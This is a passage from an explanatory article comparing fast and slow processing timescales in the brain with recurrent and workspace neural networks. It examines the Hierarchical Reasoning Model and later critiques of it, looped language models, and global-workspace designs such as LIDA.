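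Whatever the trigger, the threshold for switching has to be high enough that a cough in the audience doesn't start a new event, but low enough that the viewer doesn't keep interpreting a new scene as part of the old one. There is some evidence that fast processing also changes at event boundaries. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* reports increased activity in visual areas and in areas that direct attention. But fMRI is too slow to show whether the slow areas caused these changes or responded to them.

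### Fast rhythms within slow ones

Slow and fast processes could also coordinate through brain rhythms. In phase-amplitude coupling, bursts of a fast rhythm tend to occur at a particular point in the cycle of a slow one. The usual explanation is that the slow rhythm makes neurons alternately more and less excitable, and the fast rhythm can occur only when they are more excitable.

John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed in 1995 that nesting a fast brain rhythm within a slower one could keep several items in short-term memory in order. Each item would be active in its own cycle of the fast gamma rhythm, and the whole list would repeat with each cycle of the slower theta rhythm. At six theta cycles per second, each cycle lasts 167 ms, long enough for six gamma cycles of 25 ms each. If theta sped up to eight cycles per second and gamma stayed the same, only five gamma cycles would fit, and the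 sixth item would drop out.

This idea requires a slow rhythm to control a fast one, and the standard measure of coupling can't establish that. For example, a brain wave might consist of ten sharp spikes per second. Filtering the signal to keep only low frequencies gives a smooth ten-per-second wave that peaks at each spike. Keeping only high frequencies gives a burst at each spike, because sharp spikes contain high frequencies. The slow wave and the fast bursts appear perfectly coupled, although a single process produces both.

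Gerber, Sadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Non-Sinusoidal Activity Can Produce Cross-Frequency Coupling in Cortical Signals*, tested whether spikes can produce coupling by adding trains of them to a minute of simulated noise or a minute of EEG from a person who showed no coupling. All 16 combinations of spike height, width and spacing produced significant coupling, even though the spacing was irregular. The team also found two real examples of such coupling in people with electrodes on the surface of the brain, one in an area that processes touch and one in motor cortex. *On cross-frequency phase-phase coupling between theta and gamma oscillations in the hippocampus* shows that theta has the same problem, because a sawtooth-shaped theta wave at seven cycles a second contains components at 14, 21 and 28 cycles a second that appear to be coupled to it.

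Jensen, Spaak and Park (2017), in *Discriminating Valid from Spurious Indices of Phase-Amplitude Coupling*, accept that some reported coupling is false but argue that control analyses and other observations can identify real cases. But even real coupling is only a correlation, and a third process could drive both rhythms. The cooling of HVC is a better model for the experiments needed. Researchers would have to change the speed of the slow rhythm alone, then check whether the timing of the fast bursts and the number of items people can remember change as predicted.

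### Temporal depth and consciousness

Some predictive-processing theorists think this kind of inference is related to consciousness. In other work, Friston proposed that self-consciousness depends on temporal depth, which he describes as a system's ability to model the consequences of its own possible actions. On this view, a simple organism that only reacts to its surroundings isn't self-conscious, but one that chooses between possible futures may be.

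Temporal depth is how far ahead a model predicts, not how long its states last. A model can have it without having processes at several timescales. For example, a program with a single update rate can calculate the result of a hundred moves. But predictions made one fast step at a time soon become unreliable, so a slow state is a convenient way to represent a long stretch of time. Separated timescales are therefore typical of this theory, though it doesn't strictly require them.

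The simulated reader has two levels with different timescales, but the plans it compares differ only in the next action. A supporter of Friston's proposal could reasonably say that the simulation has too little temporal depth to be self-conscious. They would then have to explain how much depth is enough, and why looking further ahead should produce experience as well as better decisions.

Good inference over time seems possible without experience. Weather forecasting systems combine models of the slowly changing ocean and the quickly changing atmosphere and correct both with new measurements, but few people would say these systems have experiences. The human brain also seems to combine information over time unconsciously, as it did with the unseen central line in the metacontrast experiments.

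When modellers write that a simulated bird had a "percept" of a missing chirp, they mean that its best estimate of the sound included the chirp. *Perception and self-organized instability* uses birdsong to simulate "perceptual ignition", a sudden change in the model's state as it recognises a song. The paper presents this as a proof of principle and warns against concluding that such changes are necessary for perceptual inference. If they aren't necessary, a system could recognise the song without the ignition that workspace theorists associate with consciousness.

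A predictive-processing theorist can reply that experience requires inference and also a model of the self, a body to regulate or a particular kind of access to the results of inference. These are substantial proposals, but in each of them the added condition separates conscious from unconscious systems, and the exchange between fast and slow levels could be the same in both.

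## Recurrent networks with fast and slow states

Researchers can train one version of an artificial network with fast and slow states and another with a single state, then compare their scores on the same tasks. They can't do the equivalent with a brain, which would have to develop again without its slow processes. The design they have examined most closely is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network from 2025. The fast and slow areas of the cortex inspired HRM, but the separation of speeds seems to matter less to its performance than its designers supposed.

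### Time constants, clocks and boundaries

Older recurrent networks already had slow parts. In *Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model* (2008), Yamashita and Tani gave the units different time constants. Each unit was a leaky integrator:

uₙ = (1 − 1/τ) uₙ₋₁ + (1/τ) · inputₙ

The fast units had a τ of 5 steps and kept 80% of their old value at each step, while the slow units had a τ of 70 and kept about 98.6%. The network controlled a small humanoid robot that learned to handle a block, for example by lifting it or moving it from side to side. After training, the fast units' activity followed individual movements, and the slow units' activity followed the order of the movements. Yamashita and Tani hadn't told the network where one movement ended and the next began. They could then teach the robot to combine familiar movements in a new order by changing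 only the slow units' connections. On this task, the network learned less well when the two time constants were closer together.

Koutník, Greff and colleagues used fixed clocks instead in *A Clockwork RNN* (2014). They divided the units into groups, each with its own period T, and a group's state h changed only when its clock ticked:

hₙ = f(W hₙ₋₁ + U xₙ) if n is a multiple of T, and hₙ = hₙ₋₁ otherwise

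Here x is the input, W and U are connection weights, and f is a nonlinear function. Each group also receives signals from slower groups, which the formula omits. A group with a period of 8 updates only at every eighth step, which saves computation. It also reads the input only at those steps, so it can miss a brief event between updates.

A fixed clock can't follow words or movements that vary in length. In *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Chung, Ahn and Bengio had each layer learn when a segment of its input had ended. The state c of the layer above then followed one of three rules:

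- cₙ = cₙ₋₁ while the layer below is still inside a segment
- cₙ = k · cₙ₋₁ + a · gₙ when the layer below has just finished a segment
- cₙ = a · gₙ when the layer itself finished a segment at the previous step and has to start afresh

The new content is g. At each step, the network calculates k and a, which both lie between 0 and 1. After the network trained on text one character at a time, many of the boundaries it learned fell at the ends of words, although nobody had marked them. Event segmentation theory describes similar updates in people.

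In Yamashita and Tani's network, time constants determine how much of its state a unit keeps at each step. Other networks use clocks or boundaries to control how often the state can change, and HRM uses a fixed clock.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network with 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. It learns each type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, without any earlier training on text. It has a fast module, L, and a slow module, H. Both are transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, and they have the same architecture but separate weights. Each module has a hidden state:

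z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every T steps

The encoded puzzle, x, stays the same throughout. A cycle is T fast steps followed by one slow update, and a segment is a few cycles. At the end of each segment, the network computes its answer from z_H. It can then stop or run another segment from its current states. With two fast steps per cycle, two cycles per segment and at most 16 segments, the fast state changes up to 64 times and the slow state up to 32 times.

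Wang and colleagues wanted to prevent HRM from settling too early. An ordinary recurrent network that receives a constant input tends to approach an equilibrium, after which further steps achieve nothing. HRM's fast state also approaches an equilibrium, but the slow state determines where that equilibrium is, so a change in the slow state gives the fast state a new equilibrium to approach.

We can follow this with a single number for each state. Let both start at zero, with x = 1 and two fast steps per cycle:

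z_L ← 0.5 z_L + z_H + x at every step

z_H ← 0.5 z_H + 0.25 z_L after every two steps

If z_H stayed fixed, z_L would settle at 2(z_H + 1).

| Step | z_L | Value that z_L is approaching | z_H after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 2.125 | 2.75 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 2.4375 | 2.75 | 0.797 |

The fast state rises by 1 and then by 0.5. At the third step it rises by 0.625, because the slow update has moved its equilibrium from 2 to 2.75. Without that update, it would have risen by only 0.25. Wang and colleagues call this a "reset" of the fast module, which is slightly misleading because the fast state continues from 1.5 towards a different target rather than returning to zero.

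With these constants the process would never end, because each slow update raises the fast state's target, and the higher fast state then raises the slow state again. If the slow state took in 0.125 z_L instead of 0.25 z_L, the pair would settle at z_L = 4 and z_H = 1. A network that has to give an answer needs to behave in this second way, with a slow state that prolongs the computation but eventually settles too.

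### Training and halting

The usual way to train a recurrent network is to store its state at every step and work backwards, calculating how each weight contributed to the error. The memory required grows with the number of steps. HRM avoids this growth with a "one-step gradient", which follows the error back through only the last update of each module and treats all earlier states as constants.

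Suppose a state follows z ← 0.5z + w, where w is a learned weight. The state settles at 2w, so raising w by 0.01 raises the final state by 0.02. The one-step method treats the old z as a constant, so it estimates a rise of only 0.01. The correct factor is the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which is 2, and the method keeps only the first term. The estimate here has the right direction but half the correct size, which is usually tolerable in training. If the state kept 90% of its old value, the estimate would be ten times too small, and in a network with many units the direction can be wrong too. The justification for the method also assumes that the state has settled by the time the network calculates the gradient.

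After every segment, the training procedure compares the network's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights. The next segment starts from the states already reached, but its error doesn't propagate back to earlier segments. Training can thus correct the network up to 16 times during one attempt at a puzzle.

A small additional output uses z_H to estimate the value of stopping and the value of continuing, and the network stops when the estimate for stopping is higher. During training, stopping is worth 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise, while continuing is worth the higher of the two estimates after the next segment. Some training runs have a random minimum number of segments, so that the network also learns what happens when it continues for longer.

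Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three examples of how a coloured grid changes and applies the same rule to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5%. HRM also solved most of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes, on which the language models they tested scored zero.

Wang and colleagues also found a resemblance to the brain. After training on Sudoku, activity in the slow module varied along about 90 dimensions and activity in the fast module along about 30. In an untrained copy, both modules had close to 41 dimensions. The trained network's ratio of 3.0 is not far from the ratio of 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. They acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. The slow state may need more dimensions because it also holds the answer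 that the network reads out, whatever its update rate. Testing a version in which both modules update equally often would help separate these explanations.

### Where the ARC score came from

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC benchmarks, checked HRM's results in August 2025. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, gives verified scores of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The drop from about 40% to 32% is a little large, but ARC Prize saw no sign that HRM had merely overfitted the public puzzles, and considered the result impressive for such a small model. General-purpose models have since scored much higher.

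ARC Prize then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the score. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. With only one segment, the two did equally well. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which might explain part of the gap. Increasing or decreasing the number of fast and slow steps made HRM worse, but this shows only that the original settings suited that architecture.

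The outer loop, which feeds the result of one segment into the next, mattered much more. A single refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one segment to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 segments but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Training the network to refine its own unfinished answers evidently improved its first answer.

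The transformer that nearly matched HRM had the same outer loop around a single network. The comparison is therefore evidence for repeatedly refining a state, but little evidence for dividing the work between a fast module and a slow one. Calling the outer loop a third, even slower timescale would not strengthen the case for two modules, because the single network had that loop too.

Some of the score had nothing to do with recurrence. HRM receives a grid and a code that identifies the puzzle, without the puzzle's example grids. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it has never seen. When ARC Prize trained it only on examples from the evaluation puzzles and dropped 560 others, it still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% for the full version. HRM learned most of what it needed from the examples of the puzzles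 it would be tested on (though not from their answers), and relied less on a general skill at such puzzles.

### What the two states do

Wang and colleagues propose that the slow module plans and the fast module works out the details. If they are right, the slow state should contain something like a plan, whatever the task. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tested this in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* by interfering with each state in trained networks.

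On Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. Setting it to zero at one segment reduced the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points at the start and by 26 at the end. Part of this effect is expected, because the network reads its answer from the slow state and erasing it just before the readout removes the solution. Freezing the fast state was more informative because it made almost no difference, which shows that the slow module could keep improving the solution while the fast state stayed the same. Setting the fast state to zero throughout was harmful, but this may be because such values would rarely or never have occurred in training, whereas a frozen state keeps values more like those that did.

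On mazes, the fast state held the route. Rodrigues and Kang replaced one of the two states with the corresponding state from a different maze. Replacing the fast state at the fifth segment or later reduced the proportion of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the slow state had little effect until the last segment, when the network had to produce its answer. The two networks had the same architecture, but the working solution was in the slow state for one task and in the fast state for the other. Update rate alone evidently doesn't determine which state does the planning.

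Simple decoders could read many features of a puzzle from the states, including whether a Sudoku row broke the rules, with about 90% accuracy by the last segment. But removing the patterns that the decoders relied on affected the network's answers no more than removing random patterns did. Similarly, decoding information from a brain area shows that the information is present there, but not that the brain uses it in that form.

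Rodrigues and Kang also trained single-state recurrent transformers on the same Sudoku puzzles. These did about as well as HRM, and one solved slightly more puzzles. Networks that processed each puzzle in a single pass did much worse. Rodrigues and Kang didn't retrain HRM, so the settings match only approximately, but the result agrees with ARC Prize's.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM's error on a single Sudoku usually falls a little at first, stays at about the same level for many segments and then drops to zero almost at once, if it reaches zero at all. Averaged over many puzzles, the error declines smoothly, as sudden drops at different times would produce. Wang and colleagues had compared the network's intermediate answers on Sudoku to a search that explores a possibility and backtracks when it fails. Ren and Liu think the process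 is closer to guessing. In their account, the state moves around until it reaches an equilibrium and then stays there, even if the answer is wrong.

They also found that HRM can fail a Sudoku with only one empty cell. On puzzles with a single cell or row missing, it kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. This matters for the one-step gradient, whose justification assumes that the network stays at the solution once it has found it. The training set contained only very hard puzzles, so the network had little training in leaving an almost finished grid unchanged. Adding easier copies of the training puzzles fixed the problem and raised the score on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

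Ren and Liu then ran the model on altered versions of each puzzle and combined several trained versions of the network. With all of these changes, accuracy rose to 96.9%. The changes gave the network more chances to reach the right equilibrium, without altering the relation between fast and slow updates. This helped far more than any adjustment researchers have made to the network's two speeds.

### One network in both roles

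If the fast and slow modules had to specialise, they would presumably need separate weights. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau tested a simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model, later in 2025. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe it next to HRM. One network with two layers does the work of both modules. It has a state y for the current answer and a state z for intermediate work:

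z ← net(x, y, z) six times

y ← net(y, z) once

The same weights therefore revise both the working state and the answer, and only the inputs differ. The model has about 5 million parameters, less than a fifth of HRM's count, but it scored 87.4% on the hard Sudoku set, compared with 55.0% for HRM.

This is evidence against needing two specialised modules, but the Tiny Recursive Model still has two states that update at different rates. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* that two states with shared weights improved the model's Sudoku results. A natural explanation is that the network has to keep its current answer somewhere while it works on the next one, just as someone doing long division writes the digits of the answer in one place and the subtractions in another. The answer changes less often because each new digit takes several steps to work out,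 so it doesn't need a slow time constant of its own.

Jolicoeur-Martineau changed several things besides sharing weights, so the jump from 55.0% to 87.4% doesn't measure the effect of sharing either. The Tiny Recursive Model backpropagates the error through all the updates in its last cycle, while HRM does so through only the last update of each module. It also has a simpler halting rule and averages its weights during training, which makes small training sets less of a problem. Es'kin and Smorkalov reached 93.7% with a model of the same size by adding penalties that push its state towards a stable equilibrium. Like Ren and Liu's results, this suggests that much of HRM's trouble came from poorly behaved equilibria.

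Other work also suggests that HRM's separate modules are not the main source of its performance. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reviewed its design choices and tested variants in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, which Ren and Liu cite in support of this view. According to Huang and colleagues, a version with only the fast module matched HRM on Sudoku.

### Two speeds in language models

The strongest result in favour of separate speeds comes from language modelling. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, Han (2026) built a version of HRM that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in ordinary text. Its fast module updates at every step and its slow module at every third step. Han compared this model with a "flat" network that applies one transformer block repeatedly. Both had about 1.2 billion parameters.

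The fast-and-slow network reached a loss of 4.18 nats, while the flat one stayed at about 7.6. A nat is a unit of uncertainty, and a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 4.18 is equivalent to choosing among about 65 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 7.6 to choosing among about 2,000. Han retrained the flat network with different settings and widths but could not get the larger versions below about 7.5. He concludes that the hierarchy makes repeated use of the same weights work.

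There are good reasons to doubt this. The flat network's loss rose from 6.4 with 474 million parameters to 7.6 with 1.2 billion, which looks more like a failure of training than a limit on what a flat network can represent. The comparison also can't show that the difference in speed was responsible, because the two designs differed in other ways. Han's fast-and-slow network had three separate blocks, one of which encoded the input, and used learned gates to control how much of each state to replace. The flat network repeated a single block.

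Han's own tests of the slow module's clock make the speed explanation less likely:

| How often the slow module updates | Loss in nats (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Every step | 4.08 |
| Every 2 steps | 4.20 |
| Every 3 steps | 4.20 |
| Every 6 steps | 4.13 |

The best version updated both states at the same rate, even though this should have removed the benefit of separate clocks. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of update rate, because changing the clock also changed the total number of steps and the share of them that contributed to the gradient. The gates might also have let one state retain its content for longer than the other, even when both updated at every step.

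Han also froze the slow state in a trained network, and the loss rose from 4.3 to 8.3. He takes this as evidence that the two-speed hierarchy is essential. The result shows that the trained network relied on its slow module, but a network trained without that module from the start might still perform well.

Whether Han's network had a lower loss than an ordinary transformer depended on the settings. When each model's settings were tuned separately, Han's network had a loss of 4.31 and a four-layer transformer of similar size had 4.54. In another comparison, with fixed settings and three repetitions, the transformer's loss was 0.2 nats lower. Han's network also generated text about five times more slowly than the four-layer transformer, because its steps have to run one after another.

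Huang and colleagues ran a better controlled test. They trained two versions of a network, each with 730 million parameters, on the same 336 billion tokens. Both versions ran eight ordinary transformer blocks, then a group of 12 blocks eight times in a row, then eight more ordinary blocks. One version had a single recurrent state. The other had a fast state and a slow state, and used the same 12 blocks to update both. It made three fast updates and one slow update, then repeated this sequence once.

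On four of ten benchmarks, the scores differed by less than a point. The other six split evenly:

| Benchmark | Task | One state | Fast and slow states | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI) | Science questions | 37.6 | 39.8 | +2.2 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage | 40.4 | 42.2 | +1.8 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 34.2 | 35.4 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 59.5 | 57.3 | −2.2 |
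| MBPP+ | Programming | 47.4 | 44.7 | −2.6 |
| MATH500 | Harder mathematics | 29.2 | 22.0 | −7.2 |

The average over all ten benchmarks fell by about half a point. Some of these changes are too small to interpret, especially since Huang and colleagues trained each version only once. The 1.2-point gain on HumanEval+, for example, is two more problems solved out of 164. The fall on MATH500 is harder to dismiss because it amounts to 36 problems out of 500. Part of it may come from the fast state's random starting values, since a single-state network with a random start also lost 1.8 points on that benchmark. Either way, the results show no sign of the advantage in multi-step reasoning that a slow planning module should provide.

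Other design choices had larger effects. Repeating only blocks in the middle of the network, instead of the whole network, raised the MATH500 score by 12 points. Giving the recurrent state access to the encoded text at every repetition raised the score on a set of varied reasoning tasks by 6.6 points, though it lowered both mathematics scores. The single-state networks also show that Han's flat baseline wasn't typical. Even the one that repeated its whole stack of 28 blocks four times solved 55% of the GSM8K problems, which a network that had failed to learn from repetition would be unlikely to do.

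The main limitation is that both states shared one module. Separate modules might specialise in ways that a shared one can't, and Huang and colleagues were still evaluating a version with separate modules when they published. HRM-Text, an adaptation of HRM to language, has separate modules and follows the same schedule of three fast updates for each slow one. It has been compared with a shared-weight design like the Tiny Recursive Model. But according to Huang and colleagues, the existing comparisons, including that one, also vary things such as the update rule, number of parameters or amount of computation. We therefore can't tell from HRM-Text's results how much the separation contributes.

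Testing whether the order of fast and slow updates matters would require training networks with two separate modules, keeping the number of updates to each module the same and varying only their order. One network might alternate between fast and slow updates, while another made several fast updates in a row before several slow ones. If the order made no difference, the benefit of a second module would have to come from its extra weights or memory.

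Even a clear negative result wouldn't weaken the older argument for several time constants. That argument is about changing input, such as speech, where a unit that tracks each sound can't also average over a phrase. A Sudoku doesn't change while HRM works on it, and a transformer reading text can look back at every earlier word directly, so neither model needs a slow state to remember earlier input. Yamashita and Tani's robot, however, had to act as its sensations changed, and the difference in time constants helped.

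## Workspace architectures with fast modules and slow broadcast

The fast and slow modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model pass their states directly to each other. Direct links become unwieldy as the number of modules grows. Ten modules need 45 two-way links, and each module has to interpret signals from nine others. A workspace replaces these links with one small shared store. Every module works on its own input at each step, the modules compete to write to the store, and all of them then receive its content.

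A programmer has to decide how often the store updates, what triggers an update and how long old content lasts. Systems differ widely in these choices, and some artificial workspaces aren't slow.

### One cycle in LIDA

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) is a general design for simulating human thinking, which Stan Franklin and colleagues based mainly on global workspace theory. Madl, Baars and Franklin (2011), in *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle*, estimated how long each part of its cycle takes in people, then built two simulations with those timings. (Baars is the psychologist who first proposed the theory.)

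Suppose an agent has to press a button when a red light turns green. One cycle has nine steps:

1. Feature detectors register the green light.
2. The percept enters a preconscious buffer.
3. It cues related memories, which join it there.
4. Small programs called attention codelets each search the buffer for one kind of content and enter what they find into a competition.
5. The winning content goes out to all the modules. This is the conscious broadcast.
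6. Procedural memory responds with actions that suit the content.
7. These actions become candidates, linked to the goals they would serve.
8. The agent selects one of them.
9. It presses the button, and another codelet checks whether the result is as expected.

Madl and colleagues estimate that perception takes 80 to 100 ms, that the broadcast begins 200 to 280 ms after the stimulus, and that selecting an action takes another 60 to 110 ms. The whole cycle therefore takes 260 to 390 ms. A new cycle can start before the last one ends, as long as the broadcasts stay in order.

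They obtained several of the action-selection times by subtraction. In one EEG study, for example, activity at 220 ms seemed to reflect attention and activity at 300 ms matched the person's decision, so they allowed 80 ms for the choice. Another study gave as little as 20 ms, which they dropped as an outlier. The method, like LIDA, assumes that people start choosing only after the broadcast, so these figures can't be used to test that assumption.

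The modules don't wait for one another. Each runs at its own interval:

| Process | Interval in the reaction-time simulation |
|---|---|
| Sampling the environment | 20 ms |
| Detecting features | 30 ms |
| Running the attention codelets | 200 ms |
| Retrieving and selecting actions | 110 ms |
| Broadcasting if nothing else triggers a broadcast | 200 ms after the last one |

The agent thus samples the light ten times for every run of the attention codelets.

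### Reaction times and simultaneity

The first simulation performed the button task in 283 ms on average over 30 trials. Madl and colleagues put the human figure at about 200 ms, after subtracting 20 ms for the signal to travel from the brain to the hand. They attribute the gap mainly to anticipation, since people prepare the movement before the light changes.

The simulation's 283 ms isn't much of a prediction, because Madl and colleagues chose the intervals so that the broadcast would occur 200 to 280 ms after the light changed. Their range for people, 170 to 200 ms after the same subtraction, is more of a problem for them. Even if anticipation could reduce the time needed to choose an action to zero, a response that waited for the broadcast could not come before 200 ms. In a task this simple, people may well respond before they are conscious of the light, as the two-stage model of perception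 allows.

The second simulation repeated an experiment by Allport on whether conscious moments are separate. A line steps upward through 12 positions on a screen, then the screen stays blank for an equal time, and the cycle repeats. If the cycle is short enough, people see 12 stationary lines flickering together. Observers adjusted the length of the cycle until they saw no movement, starting either from a slow display or from a fast one.

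Suppose that experience consists of separate 50 ms moments, each of which loses the order of events within it. With a 50 ms cycle, every moment would contain all 12 lines. With a 100 ms cycle, moments containing all the lines could alternate with empty ones, so observers would again see no movement. People who started from a slow display should therefore stop at 100 ms, and people who started from a fast one at 50 ms. Allport found nothing like a twofold difference:

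| Display | People, starting slow | People, starting fast | LIDA agent, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half screen, with a blank period | 95.5 ms | 81.4 ms | 96 ms |
| Full screen, no blank period | 86.2 ms | 70.7 ms | 84 ms |

The agent also has discrete broadcasts, but it avoids the twofold difference because a percept can persist from one broadcast into the next, like the afterglow on an old television screen. This usefully shows that discrete updating needn't produce separate contents. The close match in milliseconds is less impressive, because if the simulated line moved only in whole milliseconds, the half-screen cycle could change only in steps of 24 ms, and the nearest alternatives to 96 ms would be 72 and 120 ms.

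Madl and colleagues adjusted the parameters to fit human data, and they say a proper test would use the same parameters across many different experiments. They call their agents conscious only in a functional sense, which does not address whether the agents have subjective experience.

### Workspaces that learn

LIDA's programmers gave its modules a common code. Neural networks that learn separately have no such code, because each develops its own way of representing things. In *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, VanRullen and Kanai (2020) propose a workspace that translates between the modules' representations through a shared format. For example, a vision network turns a picture of a tiger into one list of numbers, a language network turns the word "tiger" into another, and the workspace translates between the two. The workspace has more capacity than a typical module but much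 less than all the modules together.

VanRullen and Kanai would train the workspace mainly by translating back and forth between modules. If "tiger" goes from language to vision and back, it should return as "tiger", and training can reduce any discrepancy. This needs no labelled pairs of words and pictures. But a translation that swapped tigers and lions in both directions would also return "tiger", which is a good reason to add matched examples where they exist, as VanRullen and Kanai recommend.

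The current task generates a query, and each module produces a key. A module connects to the workspace when its key matches the query. Very strong or surprising input has a "master key" that works whatever the task. The workspace then translates the new content into every module's format at once. The translations feed back into the shared format and keep reverberating, which VanRullen and Kanai suggest may be what ignition is. Their workspace has no slow clock; content lasts because of the feedback, and complicated tasks take longer because they need several modules in turn.

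VanRullen and Kanai proposed a design but ran no experiments. Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, trained networks with a simpler workspace made of a few memory slots. At each stage of processing, the network scores every module for each slot by how relevant the module's state is to the slot's contents. If three modules score 2, 1 and 0, the usual softmax formula gives them 67%, 24% and 9% of the influence on the slot. The network can instead admit only the highest-scoring modules. If it admits two, the shares become 73%, 27% and 0%. Each module then reads from the updated slots and revises its own state.

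The workspace updates at every stage, just as the modules do, so any benefit has to come from something other than slow broadcasting. Goyal and colleagues emphasise the limited capacity. In one task, a network watched bouncing balls and predicted their paths, and the researchers measured how well it kept the balls apart in its internal representation, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Workspace | Separation of the balls |
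|---|---|
| None (modules communicate in pairs) | 0.28 |
| 2 slots | 0.15 |
| 4 slots | 0.49 |
| 5 slots | 0.92 |
| 8 slots | 0.89 |
| 10 slots | 0.35 |

Networks with too small a workspace did worse than networks with none, and ten slots were already too many to get the full benefit. A network with ten slots could in principle ignore half of them, so the drop probably reflects what the network learns during training rather than what it could represent. The best number of slots may also depend on the number of objects.

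Gains on other tasks were mostly smaller. When the network had to track an object that others sometimes covered, a workspace raised accuracy from 70.8% to 71.3%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Across 36 pairs of video games, the workspace version's median score was 11 to 13% higher after it had learned one game and then another.

### Writing once per chunk

Didolkar, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Latent Bottleneck*, added the slow clock. Their network divides a long sequence into chunks of K items. A fast transformer processes one chunk at a time, and a slow state, made up of a few vectors, changes only when the chunk is finished:

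processed chunk = F(chunk, slow state)

new slow state = G(slow state, processed chunk)

The fast part can compare all the items within a chunk, but it receives information about earlier chunks only through the slow state. Long sequences therefore take much less computation. For a sequence of 1,000 items, an ordinary transformer that compares every item with every other makes a million comparisons. With chunks of 20 and a slow state of five vectors, the fast part makes 50 × (20 × 20 + 20 × 5), or 25,000.

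The slow state evidently carried useful information. When Didolkar and colleagues stopped it from informing the fast part, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 91.3% on images of the size used in training, and from 84.4% to 72.9% on larger images. In a task with long nested lists of operations, they gave the fast part direct access to the previous few chunks instead of the slow state, and accuracy fell from 38.2% to 32.1%, so the slow state must have held information from earlier chunks.

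They also tested whether sending a high-level summary to the lower layers matters. When each layer had its own slow state instead, the network still had a memory but no feedback from high to low levels. Accuracy fell by only about one point on images and by less on the lists.

None of these changes tests the effect of slow updating on its own. Blocking the slow state removes memory from the network as well as a difference in speed, and a state that updated after every item might have done as well or better, though it would have needed more computation. The practical benefit of chunks is clearer. On a text task, the network ran 3.3 times as fast as an ordinary transformer with chunks of 40, but only 1.2 times as fast with chunks of 10. It also scored 82%, compared with the transformer's 64%.

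Didolkar and colleagues acknowledge that the chunk length is fixed and that choosing it takes some knowledge of the task. Older recurrent networks with fixed clocks have the same drawback.

### When to broadcast

With a fixed interval, important information that arrives just after a broadcast has to wait for the next one. If the attention codelets in LIDA run every 200 ms, new content waits 100 ms on average before any of them finds it. Meanwhile, the other modules continue to use the old content. Suppose a chunked network reads "the mouse in my office" and its slow state records a computer mouse. If the next chunk begins "is dead", the fast part has to process the whole chunk while the slow state still represents a computer mouse. The fast part can override the slow state because it receives the new words directly, but a module that depends on the broadcast for this information can't.

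A workspace can instead broadcast when something happens. In LIDA, a broadcast can start when one item becomes strong enough or when all the competing items are strong enough combined. The 200 ms timer is a fallback that lets unimportant content through during quiet periods. Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as marking event boundaries in a film.

Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure*, argue that repeated selection and broadcasting suits robots that act in real time. They expect three benefits:

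- The robot can use its modules in any order. Five modules used one after another for four steps allow 625 sequences, and a fixed pipeline would need a separate route for each.
- A memory module receives every broadcast, so it can learn which contents follow one another. When the first content of a familiar series returns, the module can supply the third without waiting for the second.
- Urgent information can interrupt. If a robot's touch sensor detects that an object is slipping, the alert enters the workspace and all the other modules can respond.

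Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge having no experiments or simulations to support these claims, and that the benefits depend on selecting the right content. The first two benefits are plausible. The third applies only if an alert can trigger a broadcast, since a long fixed interval between broadcasts would make the robot slower to respond. Even then, a direct connection from the touch sensor to the gripper would be faster than going through the workspace. The broadcast would be more useful for later steps, such as changing the plan for carrying the object.

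### What the workspace keeps

The trigger determines when new content arrives but not how much old content survives. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) describe attention as the policy for admitting content to the workspace, and working memory as the ability to keep it there and work on it. A designer can set admission and retention separately. Suppose one workspace updates every ten steps and keeps 90% of its content each time, while another updates at every step and keeps 99%. After 100 steps, the first retains 35% of its original content and the second 37%, so their memories last almost equally long even though the second updates ten times as often.

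In Goyal and colleagues' network, learned gates control how much of each slot is replaced, and a slot's current content affects what it admits next. This can help the network stay on one subject, but it can also prolong a mistake if a slot with the wrong content keeps admitting information that fits that content.

### Keeping the loop stable

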